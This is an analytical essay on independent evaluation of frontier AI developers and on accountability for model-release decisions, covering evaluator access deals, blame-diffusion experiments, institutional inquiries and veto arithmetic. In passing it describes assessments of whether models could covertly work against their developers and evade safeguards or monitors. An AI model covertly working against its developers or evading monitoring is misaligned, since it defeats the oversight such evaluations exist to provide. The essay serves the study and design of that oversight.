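In autumn 2026, AI companies announced arrangements meant to give outsiders that kind of closeness. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and on September 12 Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. At the end of the month, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" but did not clearly specify how.

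The companies and evaluators then had to agree on terms. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5 because they feared for their trade secrets. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text.

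Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

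Other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish. Anthropic plans three tiers, and METR is the only evaluator in the top one. Evaluators in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. Starting small with a new partner makes sense, but it means SecureBio is reviewing a company that will soon decide whether to move it to a higher tier.

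Anthropic compared the arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. But Anthropic chose METR, whereas banks don't choose their inspectors. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs also pointed out that large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff, while six people would spend most of their time keeping up with what Anthropic produces. Krell sells security services, but his point about staffing is hard to dispute.

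On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which evaluate models, and with Goodfire, which studies what happens inside them. The table compares these agreements with what Anthropic and METR agreed. The details on OpenAI come mostly from the blog thezvi, which quoted the terms at length.

| Arrangement | What the assessors examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Levels of risk, incidents and company practices | Six people; no veto on findings; narrowly defined redactions |
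| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports, with redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one training run, the company's largest of its kind | METR sets its priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring still needs agreement |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
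| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some findings to be public |

OpenAI also controls whom the assessors talk to. Apollo can interview employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, so that employee cannot raise a concern without OpenAI knowing. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had fired three people in a dispute that two of them linked to outside evaluators. Von Arx added that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

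Apollo cannot publish what an employee says on the employee's word alone. Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Before publishing this, Apollo has to establish it some other way, perhaps from logs, or get a formal attestation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is better than saying nothing, but readers would learn only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something.

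Many safety researchers said these terms fell far short of the September pledge. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni recalled that, in the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already publicly promised. Both have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also saw the negotiations. The blog thezvi called the four organisations good choices and their work valuable, and noted that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

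OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models most important for checking key safety claims. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the one METR had proposed.

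The lack of standards is a fairly weak excuse, because OpenAI could have copied Anthropic. By November METR had published a proposal for the access such assessments need, and Anthropic had agreed to something fairly close to it. A better defence is that these assessments are pilots. The second Transluce assessment would support that defence, because OpenAI has said it intends to show Transluce how test results inform its decisions to release models. An outsider could then examine what executives do with the results, as well as the quality of the tests.

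### Who pays, who can dismiss and who may publish

METR's *Featured Research* page states that METR takes no compensation for this work, although companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which they charge for model use. METR is funded by donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It therefore does not need developers' fees, but a donor who fears AI might prefer alarming reports to reassuring ones.

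It is less clear who pays the others. OpenAI is supplying Apollo and Transluce with the computing power for their tests. The blog thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An assessor that might one day sell itself to the company it assesses has much the same interest as one that owns shares in it, even if it doesn't intend to sell now. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in the CNBC report, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" One solution would be a common fund that each developer pays into, with an outside body choosing the assessor, as in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

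OpenAI has little need for a right to dismiss its assessors when their contracts last six weeks or four months, because it can decline to renew them. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that OpenAI had similar power over the Hugging Face investigators, since it could refuse later access or stop providing free tokens. There is no sign that OpenAI threatened to do either, and METR's new assignment at OpenAI suggests that the report did not end the relationship. But even without a threat, assessors can see that a harsh report might lose them access or future work.

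In a pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR let companies withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. Companies may not have joined otherwise, but readers couldn't tell whether one had left after seeing what the report was likely to say. A fixed-term contract of, for example, two years that required a published reason for ending it early would discourage companies from leaving. If a contract ended soon after a critical report with no explanation, that would be evidence that the arrangement had failed. More than 200 scientists and researchers signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation by the companies.

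Assessors can also refuse to assess a model. Apollo Research "declined to provide any formal assessment" of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to its *Scheming research* page. The public can learn from a refusal only if the assessor is free to announce it.

Freedom to publish has grown the most. The post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots, all under non-disclosure agreements, that should not be called audits. In the 2026 pilot, companies could redact their information but had no right to approve the report. METR can now publicly dispute a redaction by Anthropic without revealing the redacted content. Before that, for a review in March, METR (2026) read Anthropic's full report on the risk of sabotage by its models and judged whether the stated reasons for the redactions were sound.

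Other contracts can be stricter. Reuters saw one that let a developer bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Much of the information relevant to a model's risk is confidential.

METR has also asked developers to allow timely publication. Apollo has four months at OpenAI, and if OpenAI releases one of the models in the second month, Apollo's report will arrive too late to affect the release decision.

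## How divided work can leave a decision without an owner

An assessor can have a protected salary, plenty of time and the right to publish without making any decisions. Being separate from the launch decision helps assessors report honestly, but it also lets them say, truthfully, that somebody else made it. When the reporter asked who at Tallis had accepted the risk, all four answers were accurate, but none named a person.

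| Who | What they can truthfully say | What they judged | What they left to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | "We only advised" | How dangerous the model is | Whether the benefits justify the risk |
| Advisory group | "We only recommended" | Whether the risk is manageable | The final decision |
| Chief executive | "I followed the process" | Whether to launch, given a manageable risk | How good the evidence is |
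| Board committee | "Management told us it had followed the process" | Whether the notice was in order | Whether the launch was a good idea |

The argument against dividing the work is that a good launch decision requires somebody to compare the benefits with the residual risk, taking into account how well that risk has been measured. When several parties each handle part of the comparison, each can do its part properly and assume that another is doing the rest. If nobody is responsible for the whole comparison, the company can launch without anyone having made it.

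The chief executive weighed the benefits only against the risk described in her memo. The assessors had found a risk that they had measured badly, and nobody weighed that risk against the benefits, so her decision is not a counterexample.

### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this *the problem of many hands*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible. People usually hold either the person at the top or the whole group responsible, but Thompson thought both answers distorted the idea of responsibility. At Tallis, the first answer would hold the person at the top responsible for a phrase that somebody else had moved to an annex, and the second would give the reporter the name of a company instead of a person.

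Thompson preferred to ask, for each person separately, whether she helped cause the outcome and whether she acted willingly, meaning roughly that she was neither ignorant nor under compulsion. A person can answer the first question with "It would have happened without me" and the second with "I didn't know." The adviser who drafted the Tallis memo has neither excuse. The chief executive can say that she didn't know how weak the evidence was, but she could have asked for the forty-page report.

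Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, thought that philosophers had been too quick to conclude from such cases that individual responsibility falls short. In other work, they distinguish a *responsibility void*, where nobody involved is responsible for the outcome, from *fragmented responsibility*, where different people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility at Tallis is mostly fragmented. The adviser is responsible for the memo, the chief executive for approving a launch based on it, and the directors for accepting a notice that came two days late.

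When designing how to divide the work, it helps to distinguish three failures. Sometimes nobody decides, as when Tallis engineers used the model for six weeks and no one had considered whether they should. Sometimes someone does decide, but outsiders cannot tell whom to blame. Sometimes nobody feels responsible, which matters even if the records are perfect, because people who don't feel responsible may choose differently. Fixing one of these failures may not fix the others. For example, requiring an executive to sign off on every launch gives the public someone to blame, but nobody has decided whether to launch if she signs without reading.

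### Passing a choice to someone else

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured how much blame people avoid by letting someone else choose. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, with 20 points to divide, each worth three Swiss francs. The fair split gave everyone 5 points. The unfair split gave players A and B 9 each and the other two, the receivers, 1 each. A could choose the split or leave the choice to B. One receiver, picked at random, could then pay one point to take up to seven points away from the other players.

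When A chose the unfair split directly, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from A. When A delegated the choice and B chose the unfair split, they took only 1.31 from A and 3.96 from B. Players in A's position seem to have expected this. Only 17% delegated when nobody could punish them, and 56% did when somebody could. In a version with ten rounds, receivers still took less from A when A delegated, and A delegated more often as the game went on.

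Delegation did not clearly make the outcomes worse, though. With punishment possible, 38% of groups got the unfair split when A had to choose alone, and 39% when A could delegate. With only about 35 groups in each condition, this comparison could easily miss a real difference. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) did find more unfair outcomes with delegation in a similar game. In Bartling and Fischbacher's account of that experiment, the person who delegated felt less responsible, and the agent felt he was only carrying out orders.

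An advisory group may absorb some blame even though, unlike player B, it does not make the choice. In an experiment by Coffman (2011), which Bartling and Fischbacher also describe, a player could take $10 from a go-between who would otherwise have had to share it with a recipient. This left the go-between with nothing to give and no choice to make. Observers still punished the player less than one who had kept $10 from the recipient directly.

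Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a measure of responsibility, which explained the punishments better than theories based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions. Under this measure, each person's share of responsibility is proportional to how much their action raised the probability of the bad outcome. Suppose observers initially see a 30% chance that Tallis will release a badly measured model. The advisory group recommends release, which raises the chance to 90% because the chief executive nearly always follows its advice. Her approval raises it to 100%. The group contributed 60 of the 70 added percentage points, so by this measure it bears 86% of the responsibility and she bears 14%.

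This is a prediction about whom people will blame. It would be strange as an account of whom they should blame, because the chief executive, the only person who could approve the launch, gets almost no blame just because everyone knew what she would do. But if the prediction is right, executives can avoid blame just by always following advice. The FDA's leaders, who seldom overruled their panels on nonprescription medicines, would have avoided blame in the same way.

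Leaving the choice to a die protected A less than leaving it to B. Receivers took 2.98 points from A for using a die that turned out badly, more than twice as much as for leaving the choice to B. An executive who says that a test score decided the matter may therefore get less protection from blame than one who cites a committee, although a die is a poor stand-in for a test. Using a go-between can also increase punishment. In *Shifting Blame*, Garofalo and Rott had a spokesperson announce some of the unfair decisions. Where there was room to shift blame, receivers punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more heavily than when the decision-maker made the announcement.

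### Sharing a choice with a group

A committee creates a different temptation, because each member can think her own vote makes no difference. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered people in Bonn, mainly students, €10 to let a healthy mouse be gassed. The mouse was a surplus laboratory animal that would have died anyway, but participants learned this only afterwards. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. Another 128 decided in groups of eight, where all eight of the group's mice died if even one member took the money. In these groups, 58.6% took it, and all the mice died.

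That difference was only just statistically significant, but it appeared again when Falk and colleagues replaced each mouse with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% kept €10 for themselves, compared with 58.3% of those in groups. When people unexpectedly had to choose again, selfish choices rose by another 12.5 percentage points in the groups and hardly changed among people deciding alone.

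A little arithmetic explains why. Let *c* be how bad someone would feel about the mice dying, measured in multiples of the satisfaction of getting €10, and let *p* be the chance that everyone else refuses the money. Refusing saves the mice only with probability *p*, so a person who cares about consequences refuses only if:

*p* × *c* > 1

Someone deciding alone has a *p* of 1 and refuses if *c* is above 1, but someone who puts *p* at 10% refuses only if *c* is above 10. Similarly, a director who sees a 10% chance that her objection will stop a launch has to care ten times as much as she would if she were deciding alone before objecting seems worthwhile.

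In this game, any member could cause the harm alone, but preventing it took more than one. When a launch needs everyone's agreement, by contrast, a single refusal stops it, so nobody can claim that refusing would have been pointless. But Muehlheusser and co-authors found that the more votes a group needed to approve something immoral, the more often people voted for it, even when their own vote was decisive. They concluded that this was partly because people were sharing the guilt. Each signature might therefore be easier to get on a launch form that requires six than on one that requires a single signature.

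Voting does not always have this effect. *Voting and (im)moral behavior* (Hansson, Persson and Tinghög, 2022) reports three experiments in which 1,983 people decided, alone or in a referendum, whether to take money from a charity. It found no evidence that voting made people behave worse, and if anything it made them behave better. Linköping University (2022) extended this finding to the committees of clubs and companies, which is a large extrapolation from an experimental referendum. Still, the study was far larger than the one in Bonn. Together, the results suggest that sharing a decision is fairly harmless in itself and becomes dangerous when members can reasonably believe that objecting is useless.

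*Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations* (Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with 1,002 participants, who assigned less punishment to someone who had helped cause a death as part of a group than to someone who had caused one alone.

### From students to executives

The students in Bonn had €10 at stake and were anonymous even to the experimenters who handed them their envelopes. A chief executive deciding on a launch has a reputation, colleagues who will remember the decision and possibly a court case ahead, which should make it harder to avoid responsibility by acting as part of a group. But she also has much more to lose from blame than the few points at stake in an experiment, and she can often choose the advisers and design the process that will later spread the blame.

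The students also knew which option was unfair. At Tallis, the launch might have saved lives and nobody knew whether it would do harm, so a chief executive could sincerely believe it was responsible to leave the judgment to experts. The experiments make it plausible that executives respond to opportunities to share blame, but they don't measure how many more models a company would release as a result.

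There are some signs of the same behaviour in business. Bartling and Fischbacher quote a consultancy that offered interim executives to troubled companies so that the permanent leaders could arrive "untainted" by unpopular decisions. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, who helped conceal Enron's losses as its finance chief and later served a six-year sentence. Fastow said that if he had refused, the company would have found another finance chief, but added that this was no excuse. The researchers picked these anecdotes because they fit, and two public inquiries give better evidence.

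### Bankers and a lost aircraft

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013), which the UK Parliament set up after a series of scandals, concluded that top bankers had dodged accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". It called the second excuse the "Murder on the Orient Express defence" (quoted in New Statesman, *Five questions answered*, 2013), after the Agatha Christie novel in which the suspects all took part in the killing. The commission thought that executives had chosen to remain ignorant because they knew that nobody would punish them for problems they could not see. A chief executive who reads only two-page memos is kept from seeing problems without having to choose ignorance.

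The commission also found a "striking limitation on the sense of personal responsibility" among the industry's leaders, according to Professional Adviser's *Banking commission*. If so, bankers who escaped blame often did not feel they were at fault.

Regulators had already been approving senior bankers individually, but that had not prevented any of this. Pioneers Post's *Sanctions and whistle-blower safety to change banking culture* (2013) quotes the commission's chairman, Andrew Tyrie, who called personal accountability "little more than an illusion in many parts of banking" and wanted a new system that assigned specific responsibilities to specific people. Supervisors may have contributed to this lack of accountability. Starling's *Has Banking Changed for Good* (2023) quotes Walters and Zamil, who observe that supervisors had traditionally treated boards and senior managers as collective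 bodies, which let individuals evade responsibility.

In CMS Law-Now's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013), a law firm disputed the diagnosis. It argued that approving individuals had worked reasonably well for more than ten years, and that it was unfair to criminalise individual conduct when boards usually make the key decisions together. The point about fairness has some force, since a director who argued against a disastrous loan and was outvoted should not go to prison for it. But protecting her requires a record of who argued for what.

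The commission's report is good evidence that senior bankers used these excuses, but weaker evidence that collective decisions caused the failures. The commission heard about the bankers' defences after things had gone wrong, and it ran no experiment comparing banks that had clear individual responsibilities with banks that did not.

In the other inquiry, the confusion was about the safety assessment itself. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) traced the aircraft's safety case to the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. BAE Systems had left many hazards marked "Open" or "Unclassified". According to the extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The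 Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the company deliberately did not disclose how many, and at meetings in 2004 it gave the misleading impression that it had finished the job. The project team and QinetiQ fell into a false sense of security.

Haddon-Cave also blamed the ministry's organisation. In a later speech, the Judiciary of England and Wales' *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he recalled rules and safety processes so complex that "it was difficult to divine who was responsible or accountable for what". *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of his review, describes a ministry under severe financial pressure that was merging units into ever larger ones and outsourcing work that uniformed staff had done. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists, among his criticisms of safety cases, audits that examine how the case was produced and not the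 case itself. This criticism applies directly to Tallis, because a board committee that accepts a notice of compliance is also checking the process and not the case.

Even so, Haddon-Cave held three BAE Systems managers primarily responsible for the company's failings over the safety case. This supports Thompson's view that asking about each person separately can work even in a very complicated organisation. But assigning that responsibility took an independent inquiry, which began only after people had died. UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) records that the inquiry led to a new military aviation regulator, among other changes. And because BAE Systems misled the others involved, the case can't show how much harm diluted responsibility would have done if everyone had been candid.

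### Blame can travel in either direction

At Tallis the chief executive pointed to her experts. Leaders have long been advised to let subordinates take the blame. Bartling and Fischbacher quote Machiavelli's recommendation that princes delegate unpopular measures and keep the popular ones for themselves. They also cite a political scientist's suggestion from 1940 that American presidents give subordinates responsibility for particular goals, so that a subordinate who fails can be disgraced and removed. A safety team could be blamed in the same way for a launch it had no say over.

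Experts can do the same thing to leaders. The Tallis assessors knew their confidence was low. If one of them saw the memo before launch and noticed what it left out, "we only advised" is a poor excuse for keeping quiet. Assessors who think of the decision as entirely someone else's may also stop checking whether the decision-maker has understood them.

Sometimes each side can hold the other responsible for a decision. In an experiment, Szymczak (2026) found that people acting for someone else were guided by the terms of their contracts even though nobody could enforce them. A chief executive who makes her preferred launch date known might similarly get the recommendation she wants without ordering it. She can then say her experts recommended the launch, and they can say everyone knew she wanted it.

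A company can also deflect scrutiny by saying that a respected outside organisation examined its model but leaving out how little that organisation saw. Assessors therefore have good reason to be precise about what they did, as METR was about its early pilots.

### When divided work makes the decision easier to see

Having one person both assess the risk and make the decision would make it clear who decided, but it would also make an unwelcome estimate easier to hide. Suppose the Tallis chief executive had run the tests herself and privately thought "moderate, low confidence". With $40 million at stake, she could have written "low", and nobody would have known she had changed her estimate. If separate assessors write the estimate first, she has to accept it or disagree with it in writing, and a reader can compare their estimate with her response.

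Two American agencies provide an example of each outcome from the 1970s and 1980s. The FDA, on aspartame, and the EPA, on formaldehyde, each had findings from a separate panel of scientists. The FDA's decision was easier to judge because its head explained why he rejected the findings, while outsiders could not tell whether the EPA had rejected them.

A person who clearly owns a decision can still make a bad one. In the Bonn experiment, 46% of the people who knew that a mouse's life depended on them alone took €10 rather than save it.

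Falk and colleagues also ran a version of the charity game that is relevant to the order in which reviewers see a decision. Group members chose one after another, and each could see the earlier choices. Those who went first took the money about as often as people deciding alone (43.3% against 39.7%), possibly because the first person to take it is clearly the one who destroyed the donation. Once someone had taken it, almost everyone after them did too. By the second round, 76.7% of those who went first were taking the money, so being visible did not restrain people for long once they had seen their group fail.

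At an AI company, reviewers who join after the launch date is public are in much the same position as the people at the end of that queue. Whether dividing the work makes clear who is responsible or leaves no one responsible depends mostly on small details like when reviewers join.

| | Responsibility is easy to see | Responsibility dissolves |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate | The decision-maker reads it in the assessors' words | She reads somebody's summary |
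| Risk against benefits | One person makes the comparison and writes it down | Each party assumes that another has made it |
| Objections | They arrive while they can still change the outcome | They arrive when the launch is settled |
| Later review | Reviewers examine the decision | Reviewers check that each step took place |
| Agreement with the advisers | The decision-maker gives her own reasons | She cites the advice |

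The last row addresses a gap in the case for dividing the work. A written recommendation opens the decision-maker to scrutiny when she overrules it, but at Tallis the advisers recommended release and the chief executive agreed. Unless she has to explain why she agrees, the file will contain only a recommendation and an approval, and readers won't be able to tell whether she thought about the risk at all.

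## Assigning the decision: who recommends, who must agree and who signs

A company that gives the assessment and the release decision to different people still has to decide what happens when they disagree. It can let the assessors stop a launch, let an executive overrule them, or require several people to agree. Simple arithmetic shows roughly which mistakes each rule prevents and which it causes.

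### Four rules and one set of error rates

Suppose a reviewer passes 20% of dangerous models and blocks 10% of safe ones. These figures are illustrative, and a "dangerous" model here is one that a well-informed decision-maker would have withheld.

If the assessor holds a veto and the executive releases everything else, the company releases a dangerous model only when the assessor misses it, which happens 20% of the time. The company also holds back 10% of its safe models.

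If the assessor only advises, the executive can overrule her. Suppose the executive overrules a quarter of all objections, whether or not they are right. Out of 100 dangerous models, the assessor passes 20 and objects to 80, and the executive releases 20 of those 80. The company therefore releases 40 dangerous models, twice as many as under the veto. It also blocks fewer safe models, 7.5% instead of 10%, because the executive overrules a quarter of the mistaken objections too.

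If two reviewers each approve 20% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent, then requiring both to agree lets through 20% × 20% = 4% of dangerous models and 90% × 90% = 81% of safe ones. The rule therefore blocks 19% of safe models.

The same rule works much worse if each reviewer becomes less careful because the other exists. If each misses half of the dangerous models, 50% × 50% = 25% are released, which is more than with one careful reviewer. Two reviewers do worse than one careful reviewer once each misses more than about 45%. The experiments in which people behaved more selfishly in groups make some loss of care plausible, but nobody knows whether it would be this large at an AI company.

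| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor holds a veto | 20% | 10% |
| The assessor advises, and the executive overrules a quarter of objections | 40% | 7.5% |
| Two independent reviewers must agree | 4% | 19% |
| Two reviewers must agree, and each relaxes | 25% | About 10%, if each now blocks only 5% |

The choice between one veto and two signatures depends on how much worse a wrong release is than a wrong delay. Suppose 4% of the models that reach review are dangerous, so that 1,000 models include 40 dangerous ones and 960 safe ones. Adding the second signature stops 6.4 more dangerous models (16% of 40) and 86.4 more safe ones (9% of 960). That is 13.5 additional safe models stopped for each additional dangerous one, so the second signature is worth having if a wrong release is more than 13.5 times as bad as a wrong delay.

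Tallis could apply this directly, since its limits of 1% for public release and 10% for vetted hospitals correspond to ratios of 99 and 9. With these ratios, Tallis should require two signatures to release a model to the public and one to sell it to the hospitals.

By the same method, a veto is better than advice whenever releasing a dangerous model is more than three times as bad as blocking a safe one. But this is unfair to the executive, since it assumes she overrules correct and mistaken objections equally often. If she instead overrules 60% of the mistaken objections and only 10% of the correct ones, the company releases 28% of dangerous models and blocks only 4% of safe ones. Advice is then better than a veto unless releasing a dangerous model is more than 18 times as bad as blocking a safe one.

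The main question is therefore whether the executive knows anything about the danger that the assessors don't. If she overrules them because the launch is two weeks away, she probably can't tell a correct objection from a mistaken one. She might even overrule correct objections more often than mistaken ones, because the most capable models tend to be both the most valuable and the hardest to make safe.

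The rule can also change the error rates. If pressure to launch makes an assessor with a veto miss 40% of dangerous models instead of 20%, the veto is no better than the advice was. She could also become too cautious.

Developers usually resubmit blocked models. If Tallis submits the same dangerous model three times and each review is independent, a single reviewer has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of passing it at least once. Two reviewers who must both agree to pass it have about a 12% chance (1 − 0.96³). Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for favourable auditors. A company could apply the same idea internally by sending a resubmitted model back to the people who blocked it and asking them what has changed.

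### What shared information does to the 4%

The 4% figure depends on the two reviewers making different mistakes, and they often won't if they read the same file.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 of 100 dangerous models, and the file leaves out the problem for 10 of the 100. Both reviewers pass those 10, so each also misses 10 of the other 90, or one in nine. If these other misses are independent, both reviewers will miss the same model only about once (90 × 1/9 × 1/9 = 1.1). The company therefore releases about 11 dangerous models, rather than the 4 expected if all the misses were independent. If omissions from the file explain all 20 of each reviewer's misses, the company releases 20, as many as it would with one reviewer.

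At Tallis, giving the board committee a right to refuse would have done little good if the committee had read the same two-page memo as the chief executive.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Boeing 737 MAX as an extreme case. The regulator had let the manufacturer check much of its own aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both organisations had formally agreed that the aircraft was safe, but the regulator was relying heavily on the manufacturer's work. The same problem could arise if two reviewers rely on the same AI model to read the test transcripts for them.

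A company can reduce the overlap by giving the second reviewer the full report or, better, the time and access to run some tests of her own. It can also track how often the reviewers disagree. Two independent reviewers with the error rates above would disagree about 18% of safe models and 32% of dangerous ones, or about 19% overall if 4% are dangerous. They would have less than a 2% chance of agreeing on 20 models in a row. A long run of agreement probably means that they are reading the same summary or deferring to each other, though both could be unusually accurate. The Talmud has a similar rule, which Rosenbacke and colleagues include in a list of fifty old ways of checking power. If every judge voted guilty, the accused went free, because a court in which nobody found anything to say for him had stopped looking for a defence.

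### Vetoes, countersignatures and advice outside AI

Before a rocket launch, the controller at each station in mission control says "go" or "no-go", and a single "no-go" stops the launch. With ten stations and the error rates above, this rule would block 65% of safe launches (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Presumably it works in practice because each controller watches their own equipment and seldom raises a false alarm. Six executives who could each veto the release of an AI model would all be judging the whole model, so they would lack this advantage, and at the error rates above they would block 47% of safe releases.

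Under Sweden's constitution of 1809, a decision by the king was void unless a minister also signed it, and the minister was held responsible for it. Such a rule gives the person who must agree a strong reason to read the decision before signing, but it frees the person who wanted the decision from responsibility. That would be a poor arrangement for a chief executive who gains from a launch.

Sweden also has an advisory council of senior judges, which says publicly whether a bill is legally sound before parliament votes on it. The judges can't stop the bill, but a government that ignores them has to do so openly. In aviation, captains must now answer a co-pilot's doubts. That rule came after a junior officer at Tenerife in 1977 doubted his captain but did not insist, and the result was the deadliest accident in aviation history.

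These examples suggest a narrower kind of concurrence for an AI company. The decision owner signs to accept the risk on the company's behalf, and the head of assessment signs only to confirm that the file describes the risk accurately. The head of assessment could refuse to sign because somebody had moved the words "low confidence" to an annex, but not because she thought the drug research wasn't worth the risk. This avoids the main difficulty with giving assessors a full veto, which is that they would have to weigh the benefits.

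The narrow version will not stop an executive who reads an accurate description of a terrible risk and accepts it. Somebody else, such as a board committee or an outside body, needs the power to do that. NASA's practice for software that could kill astronauts is a rough guide to how independent that body should be. A separate team checks the software, with its own managers and budget, because someone could still put pressure on the checkers if only one of these were separate.

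### An owner, an adviser and a board

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, from the organisation SaferAI, divides these roles as other industries commonly do. Senior managers own particular risks and make the decisions, following go/no-go rules set in advance. A chief risk officer runs the risk management process and challenges the managers, but owns no risk and makes no risk decisions. A board committee oversees the managers. Internal auditors report to the board's audit committee to stay independent of the business they examine, and outside auditors supply expertise that the internal auditors lack.

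*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies against a similar standard, which requires a risk officer who is not the risk owner, and rules about what risk information the board receives, in what format and how often. The rule about format would have been useful at Tallis, where the board committee got a single page.

The chief risk officer in this scheme only advises, so by the arithmetic above, a determined executive could release many dangerous models. The SaferAI framework compensates for this with a stopping rule. The company sets a maximum tolerable risk, such as a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If it cannot achieve the safeguards needed to stay below that level, it must pause development. An executive who wants to continue would have to change the limit or dispute the measurement, and either would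 leave evidence.

The scheme has a gap when one model carries several risks. Suppose five managers own the risks from biology, chemistry, hacking, automated research and loss of control. Each accepts a 1% chance of disaster, but none of them has accepted the total of about 5%. The framework includes a senior committee for risk decisions, but the bankers used committees to avoid personal responsibility. One person should sign for the whole model, whatever the individual owners have accepted.

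### The proposal in "Who Can Say No?"

In an October 2026 paper, Rosenbacke and colleagues, a group of three Swedish researchers and Martin McKee of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, argue that people give control away to AI "one delegation at a time", rather than lose it, in organisations where nobody is in a position to refuse. They define control as an effective ability to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time to make a difference, with consequences for anyone who should have used that ability and didn't.

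They want a written record of every important decision, made before anyone acts on it. It would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse it. What happened afterwards would be added later. The decision owner must be a named person, not a committee or a job title, and senior enough to be held accountable for the decision.

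Someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the launch must raise the challenge before the decision is made. The record shows whether the decision owner accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge, and includes her name if she overrode a warning. Only an outside supervisor holds the challenger's name, so that a junior employee can object without suffering for it.

A release is the last of many decisions, and the record has to cover the earlier ones that made the release hard to avoid, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. At Tallis, the record would also cover the engineers' early use of the model.

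If something goes badly wrong, a public review judges the decision by what people knew at the time. The review should not fault a reasonable decision because it turned out badly, but it should fault anyone who ignored a warning without a written reason. Otherwise, people choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

The supervisor is the most ambitious part of the proposal. It would be an independent team inside each company, with the same access as employees, but with money from a pool that all the companies pay into. Its concerns would go to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent outside body, with a time limit at each stage. The person holding the power to stop would not report to the chief executive and could use it on a short, published list of actions:

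- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of ability
- letting AI agents act on their own outside a closed test environment

The embedded assessors of autumn 2026 have some of this access and none of this power.

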